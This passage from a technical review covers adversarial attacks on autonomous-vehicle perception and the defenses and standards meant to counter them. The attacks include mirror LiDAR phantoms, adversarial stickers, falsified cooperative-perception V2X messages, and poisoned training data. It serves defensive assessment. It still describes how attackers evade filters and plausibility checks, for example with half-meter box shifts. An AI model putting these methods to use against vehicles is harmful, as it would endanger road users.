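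Testers can skip the attack and insert errors directly into the object list. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) does this with obstacles that vanish, appear from nowhere, flicker or have the wrong distance. In that study, emergency braking starts when the time to collision falls below a threshold. If perception overestimates the distance by 10 meters, the vehicle brakes 10 meters late. A vehicle that would have stopped just short of an obstacle then hits it at about 39 km/h, assuming braking at 6 meters per second squared. Testers can find out which errors are dangerous this way with little effort, but the results provide no evidence that an attacker can cause those errors.

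### Scoring a drive

Closed-loop tests need clear definitions of failure too. *RACF* (2026), which tests patches against a car platform's stop-sign braking, counts a run as safe only if the car brakes and stops at a safe distance. Counting late braking as failure is sensible because a detector that finds the sign one second too late may still have a good average score.

*AD²* (2026) uses a driving score that multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score, so a car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian gets 50 points, the same as one that gets stuck halfway without hitting anyone. An assessor should therefore ask for collisions and needless stops to be reported separately.

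Simulated drives also vary from run to run even without an attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026) subtracts the deviation in a normal run from the deviation under attack, and counts an attack as successful only if the difference stays large over several consecutive steps.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tests attacks on end-to-end driving systems and shows why such tests need a harmless comparison. In one recorded drive, a patch with a random texture achieved a "success rate" of 100% against one model without changing its collision rate. Across all the drives, changing the pixels of each image separately led to a collision rate of 38.4%, compared with 13.6% for a single patch that had to work in every frame. The patch is much closer to what someone could print, so 13.6% is the better guide to the risk on a road.

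### Defenses under test

Engineers who use adversarial training in its full form choose the model's parameters θ to solve

min<sub>θ</sub> average of max<sub>δ ∈ *B*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ), *y*)

so the model learns from the worst inputs that the attack can find. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) uses a simpler version, retraining bird's-eye-view models on 500 examples of its own camouflage. This restored much of their performance. The team used different camera positions for training and testing, but the same kind of attack, so the result does not show that the models would resist a different one. Zhou and colleagues warn that such models can still fail against new methods.

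According to Gupta and Passerone, training of this kind generally reduces accuracy on clean data and slows the system, and it can help outsiders work out which recordings the manufacturer trained the model on.

Input filtering is meant to remove the attack before the detector processes the data. The MirrorGuard filter looks for large flat surfaces and checks whether LiDAR points appear behind them. It also relies on phantoms being darker after two reflections off a mirror. In the real recordings, it removed 96% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the others. In the closed-loop tests, it reduced needless stops from 20 out of 20 to none and rear-end crashes from five out of five to none.

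Those are good results, but the runs at each mirror angle differed only in the software's start-up timing, so they are much less informative than 20 different scenes would be. The filter also holds back suspicious points, on average 5% of a scan, for about 0.7 seconds. That delay could matter if the points belong to a real obstacle, because a vehicle at 30 km/h travels 6 meters in that time.

A certified bound is a proof that no input change within a stated size limit can alter the model's answer. The proof holds regardless of which attacks the testers tried, even if the attacker knows how the defense works. But the limit can be too small to cover a physical attack such as a sticker. Suppose a proof covers image changes with a total size of up to 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A sticker that changes 1,000 pixels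 by 0.5 each has a total size of about 16, which is about 30 times the limit.

Consistency checks compare what different sensors detect. Zhou and colleagues recommend them for camera-radar fusion but did not test one. Such a check could catch an attack that affects only one sensor, but not objects like those in Li and colleagues' study when the objects fool both detectors at once.

In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri score 30 defenses on whether they run in real time, adapt to new threats, produce interpretable results and use few resources. These criteria make sense for a vehicle, since a defense that takes two seconds per image is too slow for highway driving, but a defense that meets them still needs to be tested against attacks.

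### Why the attacker has to know the defense

Many tests create attacks against an undefended model, add the defense and report how many attacks stop working. But an attacker who knows about a filter *D* will look for something that gets through it, and so solves a different problem:

max<sub>δ ∈ *B*</sub> *L*(*f*(*D*(*x* + δ)), *y*)

A weak filter can look effective against attacks that weren't designed with it in mind. In LiDAR-SHIELD, for example, a manufacturer would have to put its filter behind the interfaces along with the network. Otherwise, the tool would search for weaknesses in a different system from the one on the road.

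A defense can also fail because it relies on a clue that a different attack doesn't leave. One older method flags unusually bright LiDAR points, because false laser pulses often produce them. Mirror phantoms are dark, so the method did worse than random guessing when Bouferroum and colleagues tested it on them. Two other defenses against false pulses missed all 191 phantoms they were tested on.

Bouferroum and colleagues also tested their own filter against a stronger attacker who knows every parameter. They first made the phantom about twice as bright to weaken the clue the filter relies on. The share of phantom points removed fell to 82% in simulation and 89% in the real recordings, but Autoware still made no needless stop in ten runs. They then placed a real object beside the phantom to see whether the filter would delete the object too. The filter removed at most 7% of a pedestrian's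 points.

That is better evidence than most defenses have. But the designers chose both attacks themselves, changed the brightness in software, and did not search automatically for a mirror setup that defeats the whole filter. They also left out curved and moving mirrors. Tests by an independent team with a reason to break the filter would be more convincing.

### Euro NCAP and the test track

Euro NCAP, the European program that gives new cars safety ratings, runs some of the best-known track tests of automatic braking. A car drives at set speeds toward soft dummies of cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and earns points for avoiding the collision or slowing down before impact. Some tests take place in the dark or hide a child dummy behind parked cars until the last moment.

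None of Euro NCAP's published protocols appears to include a deliberate attack on perception, such as an altered sign, false laser pulses or an object designed to fool a detector. The test dummies are meant to look realistic to cameras, radar and LiDAR, whereas an attacker wants the car to misperceive what is there. A five-star rating is therefore useful evidence about how a car brakes for normal obstacles, but it provides almost no evidence about attack resilience.

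Euro NCAP's methods would still make a good starting point. Testers could run the same approach to a dummy car with no sticker, with a randomly patterned sticker and with a sticker designed to hide the car, then compare the stopping distances. The main obstacle is the number of runs. If a sticker causes a collision in one approach out of 20, testers need 59 approaches for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. Searching for dangerous cases costs less in simulation. *MetAdv* (2025), a platform with 23 digital and 10 physical attacks, can run tests in simulation, on vehicle hardware and with a real vehicle in the loop, so testers could save the track for the attacks that did the most damage in simulation.

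## Data received from outside the vehicle

Track tests such as Euro NCAP's measure how a car reacts to what its own sensors detect. A connected car can also learn about a hazard by radio, so an attacker can mislead it without interfering with its sensors or the road ahead.

A message is authentic if it comes from a certified sender and nobody has altered it on the way. It is true if it describes the road correctly. Cryptography is very good at establishing authenticity, but truth is much harder to check, partly because shared data is most useful when it describes something the receiver can't see.

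A certified car can send a false message even when no one has tampered with it. If its estimate of its own heading is off by one degree, it will report a vehicle 50 meters away almost a meter to the side of its real position.

### One detection, from a neighbor's sensors to the brakes

Suppose the broken-down car on the highway is just beyond the crest of a hill. The approaching automated vehicle can't see it yet, but a van ahead can. Both vehicles follow the specifications of ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI's *TS 103 324* (2023) defines the collective perception message, in which a vehicle or roadside unit lists objects that its sensors have detected. The van's detection reaches the other vehicle in six steps:

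1. The van's perception system detects the stopped car and estimates its position, speed and class.
2. The van's software writes these into a message, along with the time of detection and an estimate of how likely it is that the object exists.
3. The software signs the message with a private key, a secret number stored in the van. A certificate links the matching public key to a permission to send such messages.
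4. The van broadcasts the message by radio.
5. The approaching vehicle checks the signature and the permission.
6. If both are in order, its software converts the reported position to its own coordinates, allows for the time that has passed, and merges the stopped car into its list of objects.

The signature check in step 5 is a calculation with three inputs:

valid = Verify(public key, message, signature)

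If anyone changes a single digit of the message after step 3, the check fails. But the check doesn't compare the message with the actual road. An attacker who controls the van's software can change the stopped car's position in step 2, and the van will then sign the false position with its real key. The message passes the check without the attacker stealing a key or breaking any cryptography. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason V2X security standards can't block such attacks.

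The attacker may not need to control the van. A roadside poster that makes the van's camera network report a nonexistent obstacle would also cause the van to send an authentic but false message. Cooperative perception can therefore spread the effect of a sensor attack to vehicles that never came near the poster.

### Points, features or objects

Vehicles can share perception data at three levels, and each lets an attacker falsify something different.

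In raw-data sharing, vehicles exchange LiDAR points, and the receiver runs its detector on the merged point cloud. This preserves the most information but needs a lot of bandwidth. A sensor like KITTI's, with 120,000 points per scan and ten scans a second, produces about 150 megabits per second if each point takes 16 bytes. An attacker can add, delete or move any point in the shared data, which is far easier than timing laser pulses from the roadside, although the result still has to look like a plausible scan.

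In feature-level sharing, each vehicle sends the grid of numbers that its neural network computes partway through detection. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes this as the dominant approach because it balances bandwidth against accuracy. An attacker who controls the computer that produces the grid can change each number separately, which a roadside device could not do.

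In object-level sharing, which ETSI's message uses, vehicles exchange lists of detected objects, and an attacker can add a nonexistent car to the list. ETSI's format also lets a sender describe the regions its sensors cover, so the receiver can work out where the road is empty. A false report of an empty lane could be more dangerous than an invented car, depending on how much the receiver relies on it.

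### Inventing and hiding cars

Tu and colleagues (2021) attacked feature-level sharing, but their method produced an average of 56 false objects per scan, many of them off the road. In a study presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024, Zhang, Jin and colleagues instead targeted one chosen place. They simulated traffic with three to five connected vehicles, one of which was the attacker, and tried each attack in 300 scenarios. The target was always within 30 meters of the victim.

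An attack to add a fake car counted as successful if any detected box overlapped the chosen location at all, and an attack to hide a car counted as successful if no box did.

| What vehicles share | Invented a car | Hid a real car |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR points | 86% | 87% |
| Features | 90% | 99% |
| Object lists | 99% | 0.3% |

When vehicles shared object lists, attempts to hide a car almost never worked, because leaving it out of one list doesn't delete it from the others. But if the van is the only vehicle that can see the stopped car, it can keep the car off the list by not reporting it. The approaching vehicle is then no worse off than without cooperative perception, unless it drives faster over the crest because it relies on being warned. Zhang, Zhang and Mao also point out that an attacker can report a box slightly to one side of a real car, and that this box can replace the correct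 one when the software removes duplicates.

Average precision outside the target area fell by less than 4 percentage points in all of the team's attacks. An overall detection score would barely change, as with the ten hidden cars on KITTI.

The team also recorded data from three connected cars at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and emulated attacks on those recordings with the Baidu Apollo driving software. In one scenario, the victim was turning right and the attacker faked a car crossing its path. With raw-data sharing, the false car appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to let it pass. In another scenario, the attacker hid a car approaching from behind while the victim pulled out of a parking place. The hidden car reappeared in the last five of 50 frames, which was too late, and Apollo recorded a collision. These results are good evidence that the attacks work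 on real sensor data, but the collision happened only in the software.

### Checking one vehicle's data against another's

Zhang and colleagues proposed a defense called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), in which each vehicle shares a small map that marks nearby areas as free, occupied or unknown. An attacker may have inserted a fake car if the merged perception data shows one in an area that honest vehicles mark as free, or removed a real object if the merged data shows nothing where their maps mark part of the road as occupied.

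The abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5%, but the detailed results show 81% to 84% for the team's own attacks. The false alarm rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for cars, because small errors in the maps matter more for small objects.

In the recorded scenarios, CAD raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. After half a second of delay, that leaves one second to brake, which slows a vehicle by about 22 km/h. This could prevent a low-speed collision when a vehicle is pulling out, but on a highway it would only reduce the impact.

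CAD works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the place in question. In the simulated scenarios, honest vehicles' maps covered 96% of the area within 30 meters of the victim, but those scenarios had several connected vehicles close together. If one car in 20 can share data, and six cars other than the van can see the stopped car, there is only a 26% chance that at least one of the six is connected. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) calls the underlying problem "verification asymmetry", meaning that the receiver cannot reconstruct the evidence that makes a sender useful.

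Majority voting doesn't reliably identify the attacker either. An attacker can send false data to one victim and correct data to everyone else, so the other vehicles have nothing to report.

Manufacturers can also limit what shared data can change. For example, a vehicle could be allowed to slow down because of a shared detection but never to drop an object that its own sensors have detected. A compromised sender could then cause needless braking but could not hide a pedestrian those sensors have detected. This rule is easy to apply to object lists. With feature-level sharing, the perception network merges the data before it produces an object list, so the vehicle has to run detection a second time using only its own data.

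### Half a meter at a time

Most defenses check for large disagreements, such as a car where there should be none. Zhang, Zhang and Mao's attack instead shifts the bounding box of a real car by up to half a meter. The box still overlaps the car, so the error looks like ordinary measurement noise.

Position errors cause harm through tracking and prediction. Suppose the error grows from zero to half a meter over three frames, at ten frames a second. A car driving straight in the next lane then seems to drift sideways at about 1.7 meters per second. If the software projects that movement two seconds ahead, it places the car 3.3 meters to the side, roughly one lane over, and the victim brakes to avoid it. An attacker can also make a car that is cutting in appear farther from the victim's lane.

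In recordings of simulated traffic, the attack moved the other car's predicted path into what the researchers call the danger zone in 19% to 50% of cases, depending on the network and the attacker's knowledge. On V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with real vehicles, it did so in 7% to 11% of cases. The abstract's "up to 50%" applies only to the simulated data.

The team also ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator. The victim vehicle braked needlessly in 9 of 12 cases, and shifting a car away raised the risk of a collision in 4 of 10. With only 10 cases, the true rate for this more dangerous attack could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

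Existing defenses detected at most about 13% of these attacks when set to raise false alarms in 5% of normal cases. Random guessing would detect 5%. Some defenses, including ROBOSAC, did no better than chance. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, explains that ROBOSAC compares results from random groups of senders with the vehicle's own perception to find a group without attackers. A shifted car is too close to the real one to stand out in that comparison.

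The researchers' own defense, PoseGuard, compares the vehicles' features only around objects that could affect the victim's driving. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks on simulated data and 49% to 53% on V2X-Real.

But PoseGuard works mainly because the attacker makes the false features unusually strong to outweigh those from honest vehicles. In single-frame tests on V2X-Real, the full attack moved the car accurately in 76% of cases, and PoseGuard caught 80% of the attacks. Without the extra strength, the attack still worked in 58% of cases, and PoseGuard caught only 9%. An attacker who knows about the defense can therefore usually avoid it by leaving out the extra strength, though the attack then succeeds somewhat less often.

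A false-alarm rate of 5% is also high for driving. If PoseGuard checked a car ten times a second, it would raise a false alarm about that car every two seconds on average. Its earlier filtering steps should reduce false alarms, but the comparison of defenses did not include them.

Other recent attacks put false objects in the victim's blind spots, where it has nothing to check them against. Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider these attacks less dangerous because the nearest error in a typical case is more than 20 meters away. That is a fair argument for slow city traffic, but with the delay and braking assumed in earlier examples, a vehicle going faster than about 46 km/h can't stop within 20 meters. The stopped car beyond the crest is also in such a blind spot.

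A mix of vehicles from different manufacturers may not offer much protection. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) describes an attack on vehicles that use different sensors and networks. The attack takes about 2 milliseconds per frame on an embedded computer and needs no queries to the victim's system. Defenses are starting to move beyond assuming a single attacker. *GLST* (2026) addresses several attackers at once, and *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) addresses the case in which the receiver can't trust any other vehicle.

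### What the rules require

Regulation No. 155 is much more explicit about radio messages than about cameras and LiDAR. UNECE lists these threats in Annex 5, among others:

- spoofed messages from someone who impersonates another sender (item 4.1);
- a Sybil attack, in which one sender poses as many vehicles (4.2);
- information from an unreliable or untrusted source (6.1);
- malicious V2X messages (11.2).

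For all of these except the Sybil attack, the listed mitigation is that the vehicle "shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives". This defends well against impersonation but does not stop malicious messages from a certified van, even though item 11.2 seems to cover such messages. A manufacturer that identifies this risk therefore has to find another mitigation, such as comparing data sources, which the annex suggests for transmitted data as well as for sensors.

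The mitigation for Sybil attacks is secure storage of cryptographic keys, which makes it hard to copy one vehicle's identity to other devices. But ETSI's system lets vehicles change their identifiers to protect drivers' privacy. If a compromised vehicle holds several valid certificates at the same time, it might be able to use its own keys to pose as several vehicles. Two seemingly independent reports of a stopped car could then come from the same attacker.

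IEEE 1609.2, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines security services for vehicle messages. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Security header and certificate formats; Release 2* (2026) is the European specification for signed messages and certificates. SAE J3224 covers sensor sharing, and Zhang and colleagues group it with the standards that secure the network protocol.

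ETSI's collective perception specification requires a signature and a check of the sender's permissions, but makes checking the validity of the content optional. The certificate field for these permissions currently holds only a version number, so an authority can't use it to certify one sender to report pedestrians and another to report only vehicles. ETSI suggests that it may be possible to identify manipulated data if there are enough independent, honest sources, a condition that also limits CAD.

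Plausibility comes up mainly in the rules on misbehavior reporting. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) defines a misbehaving sender as one that sends false or misleading messages with valid certificates, whether through malice or a fault. It sorts the possible checks into five classes, according to what a message contradicts:

| Class | What the receiver compares | Example |
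|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values within one message | An impossible speed |
| 2 | Earlier messages of the same type from the same sender | A sudden jump in position |
| 3 | Knowledge of the surroundings, such as a map | A car driving fast where the map has a building |
| 4 | The receiver's own sensors | A speed that differs from the measured one |
| 5 | Other types of message, or other senders' messages | Two cars in the same place |

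A fake car reported beyond the crest of a hill can pass the first three checks if the attacker gives it a plausible position and speed. The fourth check helps only once the vehicle's own sensors have a view over the hill, and the fifth helps only if another source has reported on the same stretch of road.

A receiver that detects a contradiction can send the original message and the evidence to a central authority, which may revoke the sender's certificate. ETSI notes that this doesn't happen in real time and treats the vehicle's immediate reaction as out of scope. So reporting can protect other drivers later, but not the vehicle now approaching the hill. The 2018 European certificate policy left the requirements for a reporting system to a future release.

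The report format also lacks a dedicated module for collective perception messages, although it has modules for messages about a vehicle's own position and speed and for hazard warnings. A vehicle that catches a false shared detection would have to fit it into a more general report. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Testing; Conformance test specifications for ITS Misbehaviour Reporting* (2024) provides a test suite for the reporting service. Passing such a suite is evidence that a vehicle reports correctly, but the vehicle could still fail to recognize a false object.

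In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies a general report format and the contents of reports on particular kinds of misbehavior. *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning* (Redmill and Srinivasan, 2025) reports on a federally funded project that deals directly with shared objects.

None of these documents appears to set a minimum detection rate for false objects or require a test with a compromised but still certified sender. Such a test would be fairly easy to specify, because the tester can write the false message directly instead of building a physical attack.

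### Datasets with and without attackers

Most cooperative-driving datasets, like KITTI, contain no attacks. The ones that do are narrower.

| Dataset | Source | Attacks included? |
|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | Simulated traffic with connected vehicles | No |
| V2XSet | Simulated traffic with vehicles and roadside units | No |
| V2V4Real | Real vehicles | No |
| V2X-Real | Real vehicles and roadside units | No |
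| DAIR-V2X | Real vehicles and roadside sensors in China | No |
| Adv-OPV2V | Scenarios from OPV2V | Yes, with a chosen attacker, victim and target |
| Adv-MCity | Three connected cars at a test site | Yes, in eight scenarios |
| VeReMi | Simulated messages about vehicles' own positions | Yes, with labels |

VeReMi is a common test for misbehavior detection, but it contains no camera or LiDAR data. A detector that does well on it can recognize vehicles that misreport their own position, but this is weak evidence that it can recognize a vehicle that reports its own position correctly and also reports a nonexistent car ahead.

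Results from simulated data can also make defenses look better than they are. When Zhang, Zhang and Mao shifted cars by half a meter to two meters, CAD detected 47% to 73% of the full attacks on the simulated OPV2V dataset but only 21.5% on V2X-Real, which contains real recordings. In the real recordings, the vehicles' maps often disagreed even without an attack, so the attack was harder to distinguish from ordinary error. An assessor should ask for false-alarm rates on real recordings before accepting a defense that compares vehicles' maps.

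### Altered updates and poisoned training data

A false message affects only the vehicles that receive it. Altered model updates and poisoned training data take longer to have an effect, but they can reach a whole fleet.

Annex 5 of Regulation No. 155 covers updates fairly well. The threats it lists include fabricated updates, stolen signing keys, and software altered before an intact update process begins. Manufacturers must use secure update procedures and protect their keys. But a signature on an update has the same limit as one on a V2X message. If someone replaces the perception network before the manufacturer signs the file, every car will accept it as authentic. To guard against this, the manufacturer has to control who can alter the network and test the exact version it is about to sign.

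Poisoned training data is harder to notice. An attacker might change labels on the manufacturer's servers or stage misleading scenes for customers' cars to record. The attacker could be trying to create a backdoor that makes the network miss any car with a particular sticker but detect other cars normally. Tests on ordinary recordings would show no loss of accuracy, because no car in them has the sticker.

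Annex 5 requires protection of back-end servers against insiders and unauthorized access, which helps prevent attackers from changing labels. It has no item on training data, and server security can't prevent a car that hasn't been hacked from recording a staged scene. The EU AI Act's clause on adversarial examples also mentions data poisoning, but the clause does not apply directly to vehicles. Manufacturers can still record where each piece of training data came from, limit how much any one vehicle contributes, and check a sample of the labels by hand. They can also keep the previous network so they can return to it if an update turns out to be compromised.

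### How far vehicles rely on shared perception today

Shared perception still seems to be mostly in research and trials. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reported road trials in Germany, France, the United States and Japan, and ETSI published its collective perception specification. Production cars with V2X radios, such as the Volkswagen Golf since 2019, mainly exchange simpler messages about their own position and about hazards, and use them to warn the driver.

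No production vehicle appears to depend on another vehicle's detections to brake or steer, so a false V2X message today is more likely to cause a mistaken warning than a crash. The driver can check the warning by looking at the road. A Level 4 vehicle has no driver to make that check, so its manufacturer would need evidence about compromised senders before letting shared detections control the brakes.

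## Arguing in a safety case that perception withstands attack

A manufacturer normally presents its evidence about attacks in a safety case, whether the attacks use stickers, laser pulses or false radio messages. A safety case has three parts. The claim is what the manufacturer wants others to accept, such as "this vehicle does not hit stopped cars". The evidence is test results, analyses and data from vehicles in use. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

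Suppose that in 500 tests, a vehicle approaches a dummy car with a sticker on it and brakes every time. To claim from these results that the vehicle's perception withstands attack, the manufacturer has to argue that the dummy resembles real cars, that attackers would use similar stickers, and that vehicles on the road run the tested software. If any of these premises is false, the results don't support the claim, even though they are still correct.

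*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method in which the writers of a safety case list reasons their argument could be wrong and answer each one. This is good preparation for an attacker, who will look for a premise that nobody checked.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle components that use AI, mainly machine learning. Its introduction explains that AI has so many uses and changes so quickly that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk. Manufacturers must instead build a project-specific assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI component.

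The manufacturer starts from safety-related properties, which Pavlitska and colleagues say include robustness, generalization, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. The manufacturer turns these into requirements for the component and for the training and test data, and links the two sets so that a reader can trace one to the other. It tests the component alone and inside the larger system, with a pass/fail criterion for every test. After release, it collects data from vehicles in use and periodically re-evaluates the safety argument.

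The manufacturer chooses the numerical limits in its safety case. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) give an example from the chipmaker Qualcomm in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. In it, a component decides whether a car is on a road where the driver may let go of the wheel. If the component's confidence falls below 0.80, the system must start alerting the driver and slowing the car within 100 milliseconds. They suggest raising the threshold, perhaps to 0.85, if testing shows that too much risk remains. Another company could start at 0.70 if it could defend that choice.

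*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been broken down into error rates for the AI component, and argues that this is not the case for Level 3 systems. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) likewise notes that the system-level safety analyses have to come first. If those analyses leave out deceptive stickers, the later steps could easily leave them out too.

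None of the clause or annex headings in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions attacks or adversarial inputs. The scope given on ISO's website covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Failing to detect a car is an output insufficiency whatever the cause, so a manufacturer could treat deliberate deception as within scope. The contents list in ISO's final draft includes an annex section on "robust learning", which seems the most likely place to discuss adversarial inputs. But the specification does not set detailed requirements for residual risk, so it is unlikely to set a pass threshold for attacks.

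### A stop-sign detector, step by step

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. The component finds stop signs in camera images. Starting from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, Hawkins arrives at these requirements:

- detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 meters;
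- avoid false stop signs in more than 99% of frames;
- place each sign within 1.2 meters of its true position.

Hawkins then combines the three into a single target for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The network must meet this target in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or up to half hidden.

The data requirements follow from this list. For instance, the images must be representative of what the vehicle's own camera captures and include every feasible combination of conditions. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads for a vehicle that will drive in the United Kingdom, so the developers remove signs that are not found there. They add artificial fog, rain and glare where real images are scarce. People other than the developers assemble the final test set, which emphasizes extreme conditions. In the fog test, the chosen network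 keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

This plan is much more concrete than the approval rules, but none of its requirements or tests involves an attacker. Its list of conditions covers a sign half hidden by an ordinary sticker, but not a small sticker optimized to fool the network. One permitted way to find test cases is "error guessing based on knowledge or experience", so a tester who has read about sticker attacks could add a test for them, but the example doesn't include one.

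Whether meeting the 95% requirement is enough also depends on how the misses are distributed. If they are scattered at random across frames, tracking software can fill the gaps. But a detector that misses the same one sign in 20 in every frame, and always detects the others, also scores 95%, provided all the signs are in view for the same length of time. The vehicle would run the missed signs. An attacker would try to concentrate failures in this way, so an assessor should ask for separate results for each sign.

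### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. Its third edition added trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL's *Intent and key principles* describes a claim-based approach that prescribes the topics a safety case must address, including machine learning, sensing, data integrity, testing and metrics.

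Of the three documents, UL 4600 is the most explicit about attacks on perception. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it lists adversarial vulnerabilities among the challenges of neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. The standard leaves most details of information security to other documents, but its scope includes foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. A laser aimed at a LiDAR should fit that scope reasonably well. The standard does not appear to set a maximum success rate for attacks.

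Outsiders may never learn how well a company met UL 4600. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that a company shows conformance through a self-audit and an independent assessment, but the assessor may be one of its own employees. The company gets no special certificate, and the safety researcher Philip Koopman told the magazine that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

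ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on developing and validating Level 3 and 4 automated driving systems. Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) describes a draft of the document that discusses cybersecurity at every step and has an annex titled "Safety and cybersecurity for AI". ISO calls this annex an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The annex is a natural place to address deceptive objects because it combines the work of the safety and security teams, but Simkin's summary mentions neither adversarial inputs nor a threshold.

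### Reports that name adversarial inputs

More general documents on AI are clearer about attacks. Clause 8.5.3 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, describes stickers that mislead a network and warns that adversarial examples often work on networks other than the one they were designed for. It also cites defenses that later failed. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes an identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

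TR 5469 sets no threshold. It calls for developers to evaluate how an attack would affect safety before deciding "whether and how much countermeasure" is appropriate. They may sometimes leave out protection if the attackers are the only possible victims. That exception can rarely apply on a public road, because a driver who attacks their own car's perception also endangers other people.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series addresses neural network robustness. The first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), introduces statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal methods, which can prove that small input changes do not alter a network's answer. GuardAI's *Review of EU and international standards* (2026), from a European research project, selected these two parts from an initial 886 standards for in-depth analysis.

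A draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), comes closest to an attack test. It measures adversarial robustness as the share of inputs that a network misclassifies when an attacker may change each input by up to a fixed amount. The assessor must set and justify a threshold before the test, so a manufacturer cannot choose one afterwards to fit its results. But the draft leaves the threshold and the permitted change to the assessor, and gives no method for relating a change in pixel values to a sticker on a car.

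| Document | Where it names adversarial inputs | Threshold for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Not in its scope or headings | None apparent |
| UL 4600 | Among the challenges of neural networks | None apparent |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | The 2023 draft has an annex on AI safety and cybersecurity | None in Simkin's summary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Clause 8.5.3 | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | In its account of robustness and a short clause on measurement | The assessor sets it |

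The EU AI Act has a similar weakness. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) finds that the Act gives too little detail about robustness and how to assess it, and leaves the technical guidance to standards.

### An argument for the stopped car

Suppose a manufacturer makes the following claim about a Level 4 vehicle: the risk that it hits a stopped car on the highway is acceptably low, even if someone tries to hide the car from its sensors. The argument could rest on five premises:

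1. The manufacturer knows the relevant attacks.
2. Its tests represent those attacks.
3. The camera and the LiDAR fail independently, so one usually detects what the other misses.
4. If both miss the car, the vehicle notices that something is wrong.
5. It can then stop safely.

The manufacturer needs a requirement to support each premise of the safety argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes a life cycle that builds the argument from the vehicle's requirements. If no requirement covers sticker attacks, an argument built this way will probably omit them.

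### Do the tests cover the real threats?

Manufacturers can start from several attack catalogs. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), collects attacks reported in academic papers and mentions that abnormal outputs in automated driving can cause accidents. A threat report from the French project PRISSMA covers adversarial examples and the threats in UN Regulation No. 155.

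These lists make it hard for a manufacturer to claim that it did not know about adversarial stickers. But they can only include attacks that someone has disclosed, and they go out of date. AISI Japan published its second edition 13 months after the first. LiDAR spoofing improved so quickly that a safety argument based on testing against the attacks of 2021 would have been sound then but weak a few years later.

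The first premise is therefore easier to defend if the manufacturer states which attacks it knew about on a given date, how it searched for them and when it will search again.

Even if the list of attacks is complete, the tests may represent them poorly. A simulated sticker may look different from a printed one, and a test at 15 meters is little guide to how a vehicle will perform when it has to start braking at 78 meters. TR 5469 recommends validating simulation models with real-world tests. For the stopped car, engineers could print a few of the stickers that did the most damage in simulation and repeat the same approaches on a track. If the results differ greatly, the thousands of other simulated runs are less trustworthy.

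### What 3,000 trials can show

Suppose the LiDAR software detects the stopped car in 3,000 out of 3,000 trials. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of getting this result is

(1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>

If the true miss rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 trials without a miss would be about 5%. A higher miss rate would make that even less likely, so after 3,000 trials without a miss, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about one in 1,000. Engineers call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

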